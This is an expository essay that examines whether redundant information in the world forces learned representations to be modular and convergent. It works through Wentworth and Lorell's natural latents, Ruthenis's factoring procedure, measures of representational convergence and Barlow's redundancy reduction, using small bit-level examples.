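# Does redundancy in the world force learned representations to be modular and convergent?

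## What exactly is claimed?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world can be usefully summarized in only a limited number of ways, and that very different learners, such as brains and artificial neural networks, come to use much the same summaries. Some researchers also expect a capable learner to store each summary compactly and in its own place, where the rest of the system can use it for many purposes. Both ideas start from the observation that many small parts of a physical thing often carry the same information about the whole.

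The usual example of redundancy is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Averaging the atoms' motion around the gear's centre in any small patch, even one of only a hundred or so atoms, gives a fairly precise estimate of the gear's rotation speed. That speed can then be used to predict how every other patch moves on average. The random motion of a single atom, by contrast, reveals almost nothing about a patch on the far side. This account of redundancy comes from *Abstractions as Redundant Information* by John Wentworth, who researches the theory of abstraction. Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, set out the expectation of modular world models in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*.

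### The basic terms

A low-level variable is one of the many fine-grained quantities that describe a system, such as the motion of one patch of metal or the brightness of one pixel. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable's value is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is given by I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of mutual information with an accurate record of it and none with a separate toss.

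Redundant information is information about the world that an observer can recover from any one of several low-level variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a quantity Λ as redundant over X1, ..., Xn if each Xi alone determines it, so that H(Λ|Xi), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xi, is zero for every i. An approximate version allows a small remaining uncertainty ε. The paper's example is the colour of a bicycle, which a viewer can tell from any small patch of a picture of it. The exact condition is stricter than requiring each Xi to have some mutual information with Λ. For example, a record of a fair coin toss that is wrong one time in ten still shares about half a bit with the toss, but nobody can recover the outcome from it with certainty.

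A latent variable is a quantity that an observer does not observe directly but that helps explain or predict what they do observe. The gear's rotation speed is a latent variable for an observer who sees only patches of metal.

For each input, every layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, each of which is the activity of one unit. The layer's representation consists of these lists for all inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a direction in the space of activity, an element of a learned dictionary of directions, and a component of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the part of the network that does the representing from the property of the input that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The argument from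 redundancy is about the property, so here a feature is a property of the input, such as rotation speed, that the network represents either in one unit or as a direction across many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, traces the idea that a concept can be distributed across multiple units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 1986.

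### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

Redundant information is a property of the world, repeated data is a property of a training set, and spread-out storage is a property of a network. Data is repeated when, for example, the same photograph appears a thousand times. Storage is spread out when many units hold the same piece of information, so the network can lose any one of them without losing the information.

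Redundancy within images and repetition in the training set can each occur without the other. In a thousand pictures of different bicycles, no image is repeated, but many patches in each picture show the colour of the frame. A training set made of a thousand copies of one image of random static is highly repetitive, even though no patch in the image gives any information about its neighbours.

The claim is that when information is redundant in the world, a network will not spread out its storage of that information. Every patch reveals the same speed, so a learner supposedly needs to record the speed only once. This doesn't obviously follow, because a network could also keep a separate estimate of the speed for every patch it sees. Its predictions would be just as good, and the extra copies would protect it against the failure of any one unit.

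### A small example

Four independent fair bits are enough to show the whole structure. Call them A, B1, B2 and B3, and let them generate three observations:

X1 = (A, B1), X2 = (A, B2), X3 = (A, B3).

A corresponds to the rotation speed, and each of the three B's corresponds to the rattling specific to one patch. All four are source variables, meaning the underlying quantities that generate the data.

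Each observation has two bits, so writing down all three takes six. But A has the same value in all three, so only 16 of the 64 possible six-bit strings can occur. These are equally likely, which gives H(X1,X2,X3) = log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The other two bits are repeats of A. Any two observations have a joint entropy of 3 bits, so I(X1;X2) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit, which is A. Wentworth's intuitive test for redundant information is to throw one variable away and ask what the others still reveal. This test also identifies A as redundant, because an observer without X1 still knows A but cannot recover B1.

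A representation is compact if it uses little more capacity than the entropy of what it holds. In this case, four two-valued units are enough. A piece of information is reusable if many later computations use the same stored copy, as when the predictions of X1, X2 and X3 all use the same unit for A. It is separately located if a particular unit or group of units carries it and nothing else, so that a change in B1 doesn't change the units for A. A representation is modular if each unit, or each separate group of units, carries one source variable.

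A network can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose its four units hold A⊕B1, B1, B2 and B3, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they agree. This network is perfectly compact, and it can rebuild every observation, because combining A⊕B1 with B1 gives back A. But no unit carries A alone, and the unit with A⊕B1 is mixed, meaning that its activity depends on several source variables. A network with six units that hold A, A, A, B1, B2 and B3 is modular, because each unit carries a single source variable, but it is not compact. If each copy of A feeds only one prediction, the network doesn't reuse anything either.

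### The argument, step by step

Put together from the work of Wentworth and Ruthenis, the argument has five steps.

1. Redundant information has a small summary. The gear has one rotation speed, however many patches it has.
2. A good predictor must contain that summary, since it has no other way to get from what some patches do to what the others will do.
3. Economy makes the predictor hold the summary once, apart from everything else it holds.
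4. Many processes inside the system then reuse that one copy.
5. Other learners live in the same world under the same pressures, and so do the same.

The first two steps are about information alone, and there are theorems relevant to both. Wentworth and Lorell prove a result of this kind for what they call natural latents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model. Nayebi (2026) reaches related conclusions in *What Capable Agents Must Know* for agents that see only part of their surroundings and do well on average rather than in every case. Nayebi also notes that no theorem can show that an agent must keep track of differences its tasks never test. In the small example, a learner whose only job is to look at X2 and report B2 can ignore A. So "good predictor"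 has to mean one that does well on tasks where the shared information matters.

The argument from economy extends the claim from what a system contains to how it arranges those contents. Ruthenis argues in *Research Agenda* that the shortest lossless description of the world would follow the programmer's rule "don't repeat yourself", moving whatever several variables share into a variable of its own until no bit appears twice. (*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* turns this into a procedure, which in the small example would return A, B1, B2 and B3.) The savings can be huge. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay that defends a more modest position than Wentworth's, estimates that an atomically precise description of an apple has roughly 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but position, momentum and a few other variables are often all that anyone needs.

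This argument may not apply to ordinary neural networks. In the agenda, Ruthenis describes a compression process that researchers would build for the purpose, and says only that similar neat structures might exist inside ordinary networks. Something in ordinary training would have to supply the same pressure towards short descriptions. A second doubt is that economy can explain why a learner stores the shared bit once, but not why it stores that bit separately from the rest, because the network that holds A⊕B1 is exactly as short as the one that holds A.

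Ruthenis also expects order because a planner and many other processes must all be able to read any concept in the world model, which favours a consistent format. Ruthenis concedes in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that the language models of the time did not seem to pool their knowledge in one place. After researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the Tower accordingly, but prompts about Rome did not lead it to mention the Tower. Ruthenis still expects a unified world model on theoretical grounds, and suspects that it seemed absent partly because existing models were not capable enough to need one and partly because researchers had failed to see it.

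The last step is the hypothesis itself. In a summary published by the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre, Wentworth describes it as the claim that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same abstract concepts, and that most human concepts are among them. A critical review, *Natural Abstractions*, divides this position into two hypotheses, either of which could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis is that many systems learn similar abstractions, and the redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant information describe those abstractions well.

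The review also points to a gap between them. A gear's temperature is as redundant as its speed, and so is any weighted sum of the two, so redundancy does not favour speed and temperature over their infinitely many mixtures. Supporters also need to claim that learners settle on a roughly discrete set of quantities, and no theorem supported that claim when the review appeared.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learners often agree but disputes the reason. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because they faced similar demands, but squid, which hunt in the same water without a spine, look very different. On this view, agreement between learners may disappear when the architecture or the training changes. This claim is much weaker than Wentworth's, and most observations of agreement between similar networks are consistent with both.

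### How alike is "convergent"?

Researchers who say that two networks have converged may mean any of four strengths of convergence. The example here is a network with two units that carry A and B1, each written as +1 or −1. For each strength, the table gives a second network that would count as a match.

| Strength of convergence | What a match requires | What the second network's two units may carry |
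|---|---|---|
| Same information | Both networks carry the information in question, here A | A and B2 |
| Same up to any re-encoding | Some invertible map turns one representation into the other | A and A⊕B1 |
| Same up to a linear map or rotation | A linear map is enough to do this | A + B1 and A − B1 |
| Same units | Each unit has a counterpart, apart from order and scale | B1 and A |

Each row's claim also holds for the networks in the rows below it, but not for the example in the row above. The theorems belong near the top. Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which one agent's latent variable is a function of another's, whatever else the other agent has in its model. Nayebi shows that two agents with near-perfect performance and no surplus memory must draw the same decision-relevant distinctions, up to an invertible re-encoding. Such a re-encoding keeps all the information but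 changes which units carry what, so it can leave two representations with no recognisable resemblance. *Natural Abstractions* gives the extreme case of a cryptographic scrambling that loses no information but that nobody can undo in practice.

Linear matches are more demanding, and some are stricter than others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) ranks the maps between representations by what they preserve. A general affine map, h′ = Mh + t with M invertible, keeps straight lines straight but can change every angle and length. A similarity, which allows only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform scaling, also preserves angles. An isometry excludes scaling and so preserves distances too. The more changes a researcher treats as harmless, the fewer properties belong to the representation itself. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a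 match at the level of isometry between networks that differ only in their random starting point. Their feature directions match after a suitable rotation but not without it. The evidence comes from a toy network and from Pythia-70m, a small language model.

One-to-one matching of units is the strictest standard, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes. It still ignores the order of the units, which is arbitrary, as do most of the measures surveyed in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call a match up to an affine map "weak alignment" and a match of individual units "strong alignment", and prove that weak alignment implies strong alignment under certain conditions. Their definition of strong alignment counts identical units once, so two networks can be strongly aligned even if one represents a feature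 with a single unit and the other with three identical units. Even the strictest form of convergence therefore doesn't show whether a network stores things only once.

For the claim about modularity, the difference between the last two rows of the table matters most. Both units are mixed in the network with A + B1 and A − B1, yet it is a perfect linear match for the network with A and B1. A linear match between two trained networks is thus compatible with both, one or neither being modular. Only a comparison of single units, or of separate groups of units, can show that two networks divide the world into the same parts. The choice of comparison also affects whether networks seem to converge at all. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points to recent work in which apparent convergence depended crucially on the similarity score.

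## Does redundancy guarantee a small summary that every good predictor contains?

Wentworth has tried to prove versions of the argument's first two steps, that redundant information has a small summary and that a good predictor must contain that summary. An early attempt uses a procedure that discards and redraws variables one at a time. A later one, with Lorell, uses two conditions that a latent variable must meet. The later theorems hold, but only for much weaker senses of "small" and "contain" than the argument needs.

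### The resampling test

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* defines redundant information through a procedure that starts with a set of variables, a probability distribution over them and one value for each variable.

1. Pick a variable and throw its value away.
2. Draw a new value for it from the distribution, given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Ask what the final values still reveal about the original ones.

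Any information that survives the redrawing is redundant. Wentworth's first illustration uses the genomes of many people. Where all the other genomes agree, a redrawn genome will agree with them. Where one genome in ten carries a mutation, the redrawn genome gets it with a probability of roughly 10%, whatever the discarded genome had. Redrawing therefore preserves what the population has in common and loses what distinguishes an individual.

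In the example with X1 = (A, B1), X2 = (A, B2) and X3 = (A, B3), redrawing X1 given the other two observations keeps A, because both of them contain it, but replaces B1 with a new coin toss. After all three observations have been redrawn, A is the only one of the original four bits that remains.

Occasional errors are enough to destroy this shared information, as a coin and its written record show. If the record is always right, the procedure restores each from the other, and the bit lasts forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redrawn value matches the current value of the other with probability 0.9. After t rounds, each of which redraws both, the coin shows its original side with probability ½(1 + 0.64ᵗ). That is 82% after one round, 63% after three, 55% after five, and within a billionth of 50% after fifty. The roughly half a bit that the coin and record initially shared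 is eventually lost. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the only information that survives is the value of a deterministic constraint, meaning a pair of functions for which f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) with probability 1.

Many useful quantities fall between these two cases. One example is the length of a stick measured n times, with an independent error of standard deviation σ each time. Wentworth treats the length as one more variable, and alternates between redrawing the length given all the measurements and redrawing all the measurements given the length. Each redraw shifts the length by about σ/√n. The shifts go in random directions and partly cancel, so T redraws produce a drift of about σ√(T/n). If σ is 1 millimetre and there are 100 measurements, the length drifts by about 1 millimetre in 100 redraws and by a centimetre in 10,000. With a million measurements, 100 redraws move it by about a hundredth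 of a millimetre.

Whether the length survives therefore depends on which grows faster, the number of measurements or the number of redraws. Wentworth counts the length as approximately conserved when n is large, and leaves the proper handling of the two limits to mathematicians. The difficulty is general because the procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, as *Natural Abstractions* points out. Gibbs sampling is a standard way to sample from a complicated distribution, and statisticians rely on its samples to stop depending on the starting point, preferably quickly. In a finite system where every combination of values is possible, this dependence always disappears eventually, although it can take exponentially long in a large system. Unless the constraints are exact, redundancy under this test is a matter of degree.

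Some information also passes the test even though no single variable carries it. Suppose two observations are independent fair bits and a third is their exclusive or. Any two of them determine the remaining one, so redrawing one bit always restores its value. Yet knowing one bit gives no information about either of the others. Information that a group of variables carries together, but no smaller part of the group carries, is called synergistic. *Natural Abstractions* suggests redrawing several variables at a time, so that only information present in many places survives. Redrawing two of these three bits at a time eventually erases both original bits.

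### Information at a distance

An older result of Wentworth's, *The Telephone Theorem*, concerns systems in which information has to travel. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line and errors accumulate. If each player flips a one-bit message 10% of the time, the message is right only 55% of the time after ten players. The nested layers of metal in a gear correspond to the players, since each layer touches only its neighbours.

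Informally, the theorem is that over a long enough chain, information about the starting point either survives perfectly or disappears completely. The surviving information is what an observer could calculate from any one of the distant layers. Each layer gets its information about the start through the layer before it, so the mutual information between the start and the nth layer cannot rise as n grows. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, successive layers support practically the same predictions about the start, and those predictions are the conserved summary.

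*Natural Abstractions* gives a full formal proof of this. A stronger claim in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* has weaker support. Wentworth argued there that anything every distant layer reveals must also survive resampling, because the other layers still hold it when one patch loses its value. The conserved quantities would then be the only link between far-apart parts of a system, whichever direction counts as "far". In the gear, the rattling of two distant patches would be independent given the rotation speed. But the argument depends on an earlier theorem, that the parts of a system still interact only with their neighbours once the conserved quantities are known. Wentworth later told the critics that the proof sketch for that theorem was wrong.

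The telephone theorem also does not limit how much information survives. A chain of perfect photocopies passes on the whole document, however long it is.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's latent variable must be a function of another agent's. Their answer uses two conditions and does not involve layers or infinite chains.

The first condition is mediation. A latent variable Λ is a mediator if the observed variables are independent of each other given its value:

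P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ).

The bias of a die is a mediator between its rolls. If the bias is unknown, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but once it is known, the earlier rolls don't help predict the next one. The other condition is redundancy in the exact sense, which means that each Xi alone determines Λ. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The paper's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are independent.

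Bit A passes both tests in the three-observation example. Every observation includes A, so H(A|Xi) = 0 for each i. Once A is fixed, only the three B's vary, and they are independent fair bits. Each possible triple of observations then has probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, as mediation requires. Other candidates fail at least one test.

| Candidate | Is it a mediator? | Does each observation reveal it? |
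|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| The pair (A, B1) | Yes | No, X2 and X3 don't reveal B1 |
| A constant | No, A still links the observations | Yes, trivially |
| A⊕B1 | No, A still links X2 and X3 | No, only X1 reveals it |

The central theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any quantity Λ′ that each observed variable determines. Wentworth and Lorell explain that information can get from X1 to X2 only through Λ, so Λ′, which is present on both sides, must have passed through Λ. In the exact case, Λ′ equals some function of X1 and also some function of X2. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so these two functions are too. But the functions always have the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for any given value of Λ.

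A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant quantity, since it determines every other redundant quantity. Any two natural latents over the same variables determine each other, so they differ only by a re-encoding. In the example, every natural latent is A or a relabelling of it, such as 1 − A.

### How much error the theorem tolerates

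Real systems seldom meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the failures in bits. For two observed variables, the mediation error is the mutual information that X1 and X2 still share given Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one of them. If these errors are at most ε_med and ε_red, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In the paper's worked case, an observer tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The tosses are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority, and a more careful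 calculation halves this bound. A rough estimate gives a similar number, because the majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which happens 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then at most one bit. The majority is not a natural latent, because the exact bias still links the two batches.

An earlier, looser definition of natural latents required each observation to reveal as much about the latent variable as all the observations together, even if its exact value remained unknown. A reader's example in the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is the temperature that decides both whether a mirror fogs and whether someone has goose pimples. If both change at the same threshold, checking the skin after the mirror gives no more information about the temperature, but its exact value remains unknown. Only the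 coarser fact of whether the temperature is above the threshold meets the strict definition. The post announced in August 2025 that an approximate natural latent of the looser kind always implies one of the strict kind. One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The theorems above don't depend on this result, because they use the strict definition.

### When a natural latent exists

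The theorems apply only when a natural latent exists. An exact natural latent exists if and only if the observed variables satisfy a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value. This is the same kind of constraint that unlimited resampling preserves.

The coin with the unreliable record has no exact natural latent. All four combinations of coin and record can occur, so only a constant can be recovered with certainty from each one alone, and a constant doesn't explain why they usually agree. The obvious approximations also have large errors, given that the coin carries only one bit. Using the coin itself as the latent variable gives perfect mediation, but the record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Using a constant gives perfect redundancy, but leaves all 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained. So two variables can share a lot of information without having a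 neat summary of it.

Sometimes a variable is redundant only across larger pieces of the data. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is not redundant across single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 rolls as one variable and the next 500 as another. Either batch gives about the same estimate of the bias, so the bias becomes an approximate natural latent. Using fewer, larger pieces also tightens the guarantee, because the error bound grows with the number of variables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* adds that redundancy across two or three such pieces is enough to show that two agents' latent variables match.

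### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about convergence between two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. The agents assign the same probabilities to the observations and agree on how to divide them into two parts, X1 and X2. Each agent has a latent variable that mediates between the two parts. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

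The "if" half restates the central theorem. Bob's latent variable is a mediator, so it determines Alice's natural latent. The "only if" half holds because the definition of a mediator allows Bob to use either raw observation, X1 or X2, as his latent variable. X1 mediates between X1 and X2 because, once X1 is known, X2 reveals nothing more about it, and X2 qualifies for the same reason. Alice's latent variable must therefore be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

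Because of this loophole, the theorem implies little about Bob's model. In the three-observation example, Bob can store X1 whole. He then stores two bits when one would be enough, and A is just part of a record of everything he saw. For a gear, Bob could keep a list of the positions and velocities of a hundred atoms in one patch. The list contains the rotation speed in the sense that someone could calculate it from the list, but Bob need never have done so. Since every observation reveals the natural latent, any system that keeps one observation intact contains it, including the input layer of an untrained network.

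The network from the first section whose units hold A⊕B1, B1, B2 and B3 also passes. Its four units together are a mediator and determine A, although no single unit does so alone. The theorem guarantees only the weakest of the four strengths of convergence, which is that both models hold the same information.

The assumptions also exclude some systems that predict well. A network that reports only whether a gear turns clockwise can be right every time while keeping a single bit. That bit is not a mediator, because two patches of the gear's metal still share the rotation speed once the direction is known, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A network that reads X1 and gives the exact probability of every possible X2 does have a mediator, because those probabilities capture everything in X1 that bears on X2. The paper also allows for error in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice's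 and Bob's predictions are exactly equal, which will rarely be true of two separately trained networks.

### The choice of variables

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote *Natural Abstractions* in 2023, before the natural latents paper. Apart from the complaint that information theory ignores how a system encodes what it knows, their most basic objection is that every definition of redundancy depends on how someone divides the world into variables. Adding a copy of a variable is enough to change what counts as redundant. If we add a second copy of X1 to the three observations, B1 now survives the resampling test, because it can be recovered from one copy when the other is resampled.

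Their main example does not rely on copying. Two particles on a line are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. You can tell which side the pair is on from either position alone, so that fact is redundant. A physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundancy.

Suppose the two particles are both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Either position then almost always identifies the side, so the side is very nearly a perfect natural latent, with an entropy of one bit. If we instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the difference between the two positions, these variables are independent, and their only natural latent is a constant. The physical system hasn't changed, and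 either description can be computed exactly from the other.

Wentworth and Lorell keep this dependence. They assume that the agents can agree on some division, and say they usually picture the parts as separate in space or time. There is a reasonable case for this, because physical influences pass between neighbours, which makes regions of space less arbitrary as variables than quantities that combine distant places. The theorem also requires the agents to share only one division into two parts, rather than a list of every variable.

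But locality doesn't determine how big the parts should be. You can infer a gear's rotation from a patch of it but not from a single atom, and a die's bias from 500 rolls but not from one. Physics also uses quantities that combine distant places, such as the centre of mass. For the argument about learners, it would be enough if all learners started from similar parts in practice. That is plausible for two networks that receive the same pixels, but it is an additional assumption about learners that doesn't follow from the redundancy of the data.

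### Size, distance and selection

*Natural Abstractions* also objects that the early theorems describe infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at finite distances. The telephone theorem covers only information that survives an infinite chain. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise has erased that information by the time it could reach another galaxy. The work on natural latents largely answers this objection. Its theorems apply to as few as two variables and come with explicit error bounds, and Wentworth and Lorell described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. They have not shown whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction or whether each level blends gradually into the next.

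The complaint about the summary's size remains. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth called it "basically proven" that a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can represent the information relevant far away. In the same passage, he acknowledged that the proofs had not yet dealt with the summary's dimension. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that this was exactly what needed to be proved. One of them later recalled finding little disagreement with Wentworth on specifics in a brief exchange, but still thought Wentworth's writing on the subject was wildly more optimistic than their own view.

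Under the 2025 definition, a natural latent can be computed from any single observed variable, so its entropy can't exceed that of the least informative one. In the small example, this limit is two bits, and the latent's actual entropy is one bit. But the limit can be too large to guarantee a small summary. If a hundred variables are copies of the same random file of a million bits, their natural latent is the whole file, which is everything there is to know about the system.

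Whether summaries are small therefore depends on facts about our universe. Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that good low-dimensional summaries exist at large distances, and they give physical reasons to expect this. Influences must pass through many intermediate places that each add noise, and chaos magnifies small disturbances until most details are unrecoverable. The gear fits this description well. But the support comes from physics and examples, not from the theorems, which would also hold in a world where nearly everything was redundant.

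The largest gap concerns learning. Chan, Lang and Jenner found no selection theorem, meaning a proof that systems under a given pressure will develop a given property, for any version of the claim that learners converge. A later reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* argued more specifically that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of which abstractions a learner can acquire with limited data and computing power. In the AXRP interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth treated abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured and modularity as a matter of how a system is organised inside. He kept the two concepts separate so that a link between them would be a substantive claim that has to be proved. He also thought that researchers still lacked the right language for modularity, because what matters is the flow of information between subsystems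 and nobody had a good way to measure it.

Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition, but no theorem, for why selection would favour natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a system that must cope with losing any single input should tend to track it. The first argument depends on the channel being narrow. In the small example, suppose one part of a system reads X1 and sends a message to another part, which has to predict X2. If the message can hold only one bit, the best choice is A, up to relabelling. If it can hold two bits, the pair A⊕B1 and B1 works just as well as A, and so does an unprocessed copy of X1.

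## Does removing repetition divide a model into separate parts?

The third step of the argument is that a predictor that must be economical stores shared information once, separately from everything else. Ruthenis bases this on the claim in *Research Agenda* that the shortest lossless description never repeats information. Removing repetition separates the parts in tidy examples, but the shortest description may not always have separate parts, and some ways of separating them make the description longer.

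### Ruthenis's factoring procedure

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* sets the task of finding new variables, each a function of the observed ones, that together keep all the information and whose entropies have the smallest possible sum. That sum can't be less than the joint entropy of the observations, and it equals the joint entropy only if the new variables are independent. The basic five-step procedure assumes no synergistic information.

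1. List every subset of the observed variables.
2. For each subset, define a variable that holds everything its members all have in common.
3. Remove from it whatever the variables for larger subsets containing this one already hold.
4. Delete any variable that is now empty.
5. Order the rest, with the variable for a larger subset above the variables for the subsets inside it.

The three observations X1 = (A, B1), X2 = (A, B2) and X3 = (A, B3) have seven nonempty subsets. All three observations share A. Each pair shares only A, so the variables for the pairs are empty after the subtraction. Each single observation keeps its own B. The result has A at the top and B1, B2 and B3 below it, which shortens the description from six bits to four, the joint entropy.

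An example with two levels of sharing can be adapted from one of Ruthenis's, a photograph of dogs and sculptures. Take four patches of the picture, two on a dog and two on a statue. L is the lighting, D is the colour of the dog's coat, S is the type of stone, and each patch also has a detail of its own. All are independent fair bits:

X1 = (L, D, B1), X2 = (L, D, B2), X3 = (L, S, B3), X4 = (L, S, B4).

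| Subset | What its members share | What is left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All four patches | L | L |
| Each set of three | L | Nothing |
| The two dog patches | L and D | D |
| The two statue patches | L and S | S |
| Each of the other four pairs | L | Nothing |
| Each single patch | All three of its bits | Its own B |

The patches take 12 bits when written out in full. Storing L once reduces this to 9, and then storing D and S once each reduces it to 7, which is again the joint entropy. This layout is also useful because someone could change L, reassemble the patches and get the same scene in a different light.

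The separated pieces are not always concepts that a person would recognise. In Ruthenis's example of a toy shop's stock list, one variable holds what all products share and another holds what toys share beyond that. The second is a correction to "product" and may mean nothing without the first. Subtraction also doesn't uniquely determine what remains. Given A, either B1 or A⊕B1 is enough to recover X1, and both are independent of A. The procedure therefore gives A its own variable but doesn't guarantee one for B1.

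Two practical difficulties remain. A set of n variables has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so an image of only 100 pixels has more than 10³⁰, and Ruthenis accepts that any real implementation would need shortcuts. The procedure also assumes that some function can extract the shared information at least approximately, and this fails for the coin and its record that is wrong one time in ten. An exact version finds nothing to extract and leaves both as they are, at 2 bits, although their joint entropy is only 1.47 bits. A shorter description consists of the coin (1 bit) and a note of whether the record is wrong (0.47 bits). The record and the same note would do equally well, but neither description consists of a shared part and two private parts.

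### Barlow's redundancy reduction

Long before the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physiologist Horace Barlow (1961) proposed that reducing redundancy is an important principle in the organisation of sensory pathways. He used "redundancy" in Claude Shannon's sense, meaning the gap between how much information a channel could carry and how much it does carry. By this definition, a single unit that is almost always off is redundant even if no other unit repeats its information.

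A code with no dependence between its units is called factorial, because the probability of any pattern of activity is the product of the probabilities for the single units:

P(u1, ..., un) = P(u1) × ... × P(un).

Independent component analysis, a statistical method that searches for factorial codes, can separate mixed sounds, and it finds short edges in photographs. So looking for independence sometimes recovers meaningful parts. But a factorial code need not be modular. Four units that hold A, B1, B2 and B3 form a factorial code, and so do four that hold A⊕B1, B1, B2 and B3, even though the first of these mixes A with B1.

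Forty years later, Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, concluded that the original idea was right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to emphasise compression and savings in neurons. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain the fibres of just over two million cells, while the first visual area of the cortex alone has about a billion neurons. If the cortex has more capacity but receives no extra information, redundancy must increase.

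The other reason was that compressed codes are bad for learning. To learn what an event predicts, an animal has to estimate how often the event happens. A compressed code typically has many units active at once, and none of them is active for that event alone. Adding up their activity therefore counts other events too, which makes the estimate less reliable. Barlow and Gardner-Medwin calculated that, in a simple model, ten on-off units are enough to give each of 1,000 inputs its own pattern, but reliably counting how often each input occurs takes about 1,000 units. A more complex model needed fewer, though still far more than ten.

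The same problem appears in the four-bit example. Suppose A, which was 1 half the time, becomes 1 nine times out of ten. If one unit holds A, counting how often that unit is on reveals the change. If the units hold A⊕B1 and B1 instead, each is still on half the time, and only counting how often both are on together reveals the change.

Barlow's revised advice was to make hidden redundancy explicit instead of removing it. This favours giving important quantities their own units because such units are easier to use, even though Barlow expected them to require more neurons.

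### Information that only a group carries

Ruthenis initially set synergistic information aside but soon had to include it. No single atom in a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. A skull or a strand of DNA does reveal it, but only through how its many atoms are arranged. Ruthenis therefore proposes that "dog" is redundant across groups of atoms, and that each group carries the information synergistically.

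To include such cases, Ruthenis defines a synergistic variable for each set of variables. It contains as much information as possible about the whole set but none about any smaller part of it. For two independent fair bits U and V, it is U⊕V. The extended procedure computes the synergistic variable for every subset, adds these to the original variables, and factors the enlarged collection as before.

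Subtracting shared information doesn't work here. U, V and U⊕V are pairwise independent, so no two of them share any information to subtract, and the description uses three bits for two bits of information.

The excess can grow exponentially. With n independent fair bits, every subset of two or more adds a bit that records whether the subset contains an odd number of 1s. No two of these bits share any information, so the procedure ends with 2ⁿ − 1 bits, including the originals. Ten fair coin tosses have no structure to find, but their description grows from 10 bits to 1,023. In the three-observation example, the extended procedure adds B1⊕B2, B1⊕B3, B2⊕B3 and B1⊕B2⊕B3, which makes the description eight bits long, compared with six for the original observations.

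Ruthenis recognises the two-bit case as a serious problem and tentatively suggests that the extra bit may not be an overcount. Synergistic information might describe the kind of system that produced the data. If so, the total should include the system's laws as well as its state. That would not help with the ten coin tosses, where there are no laws to describe.

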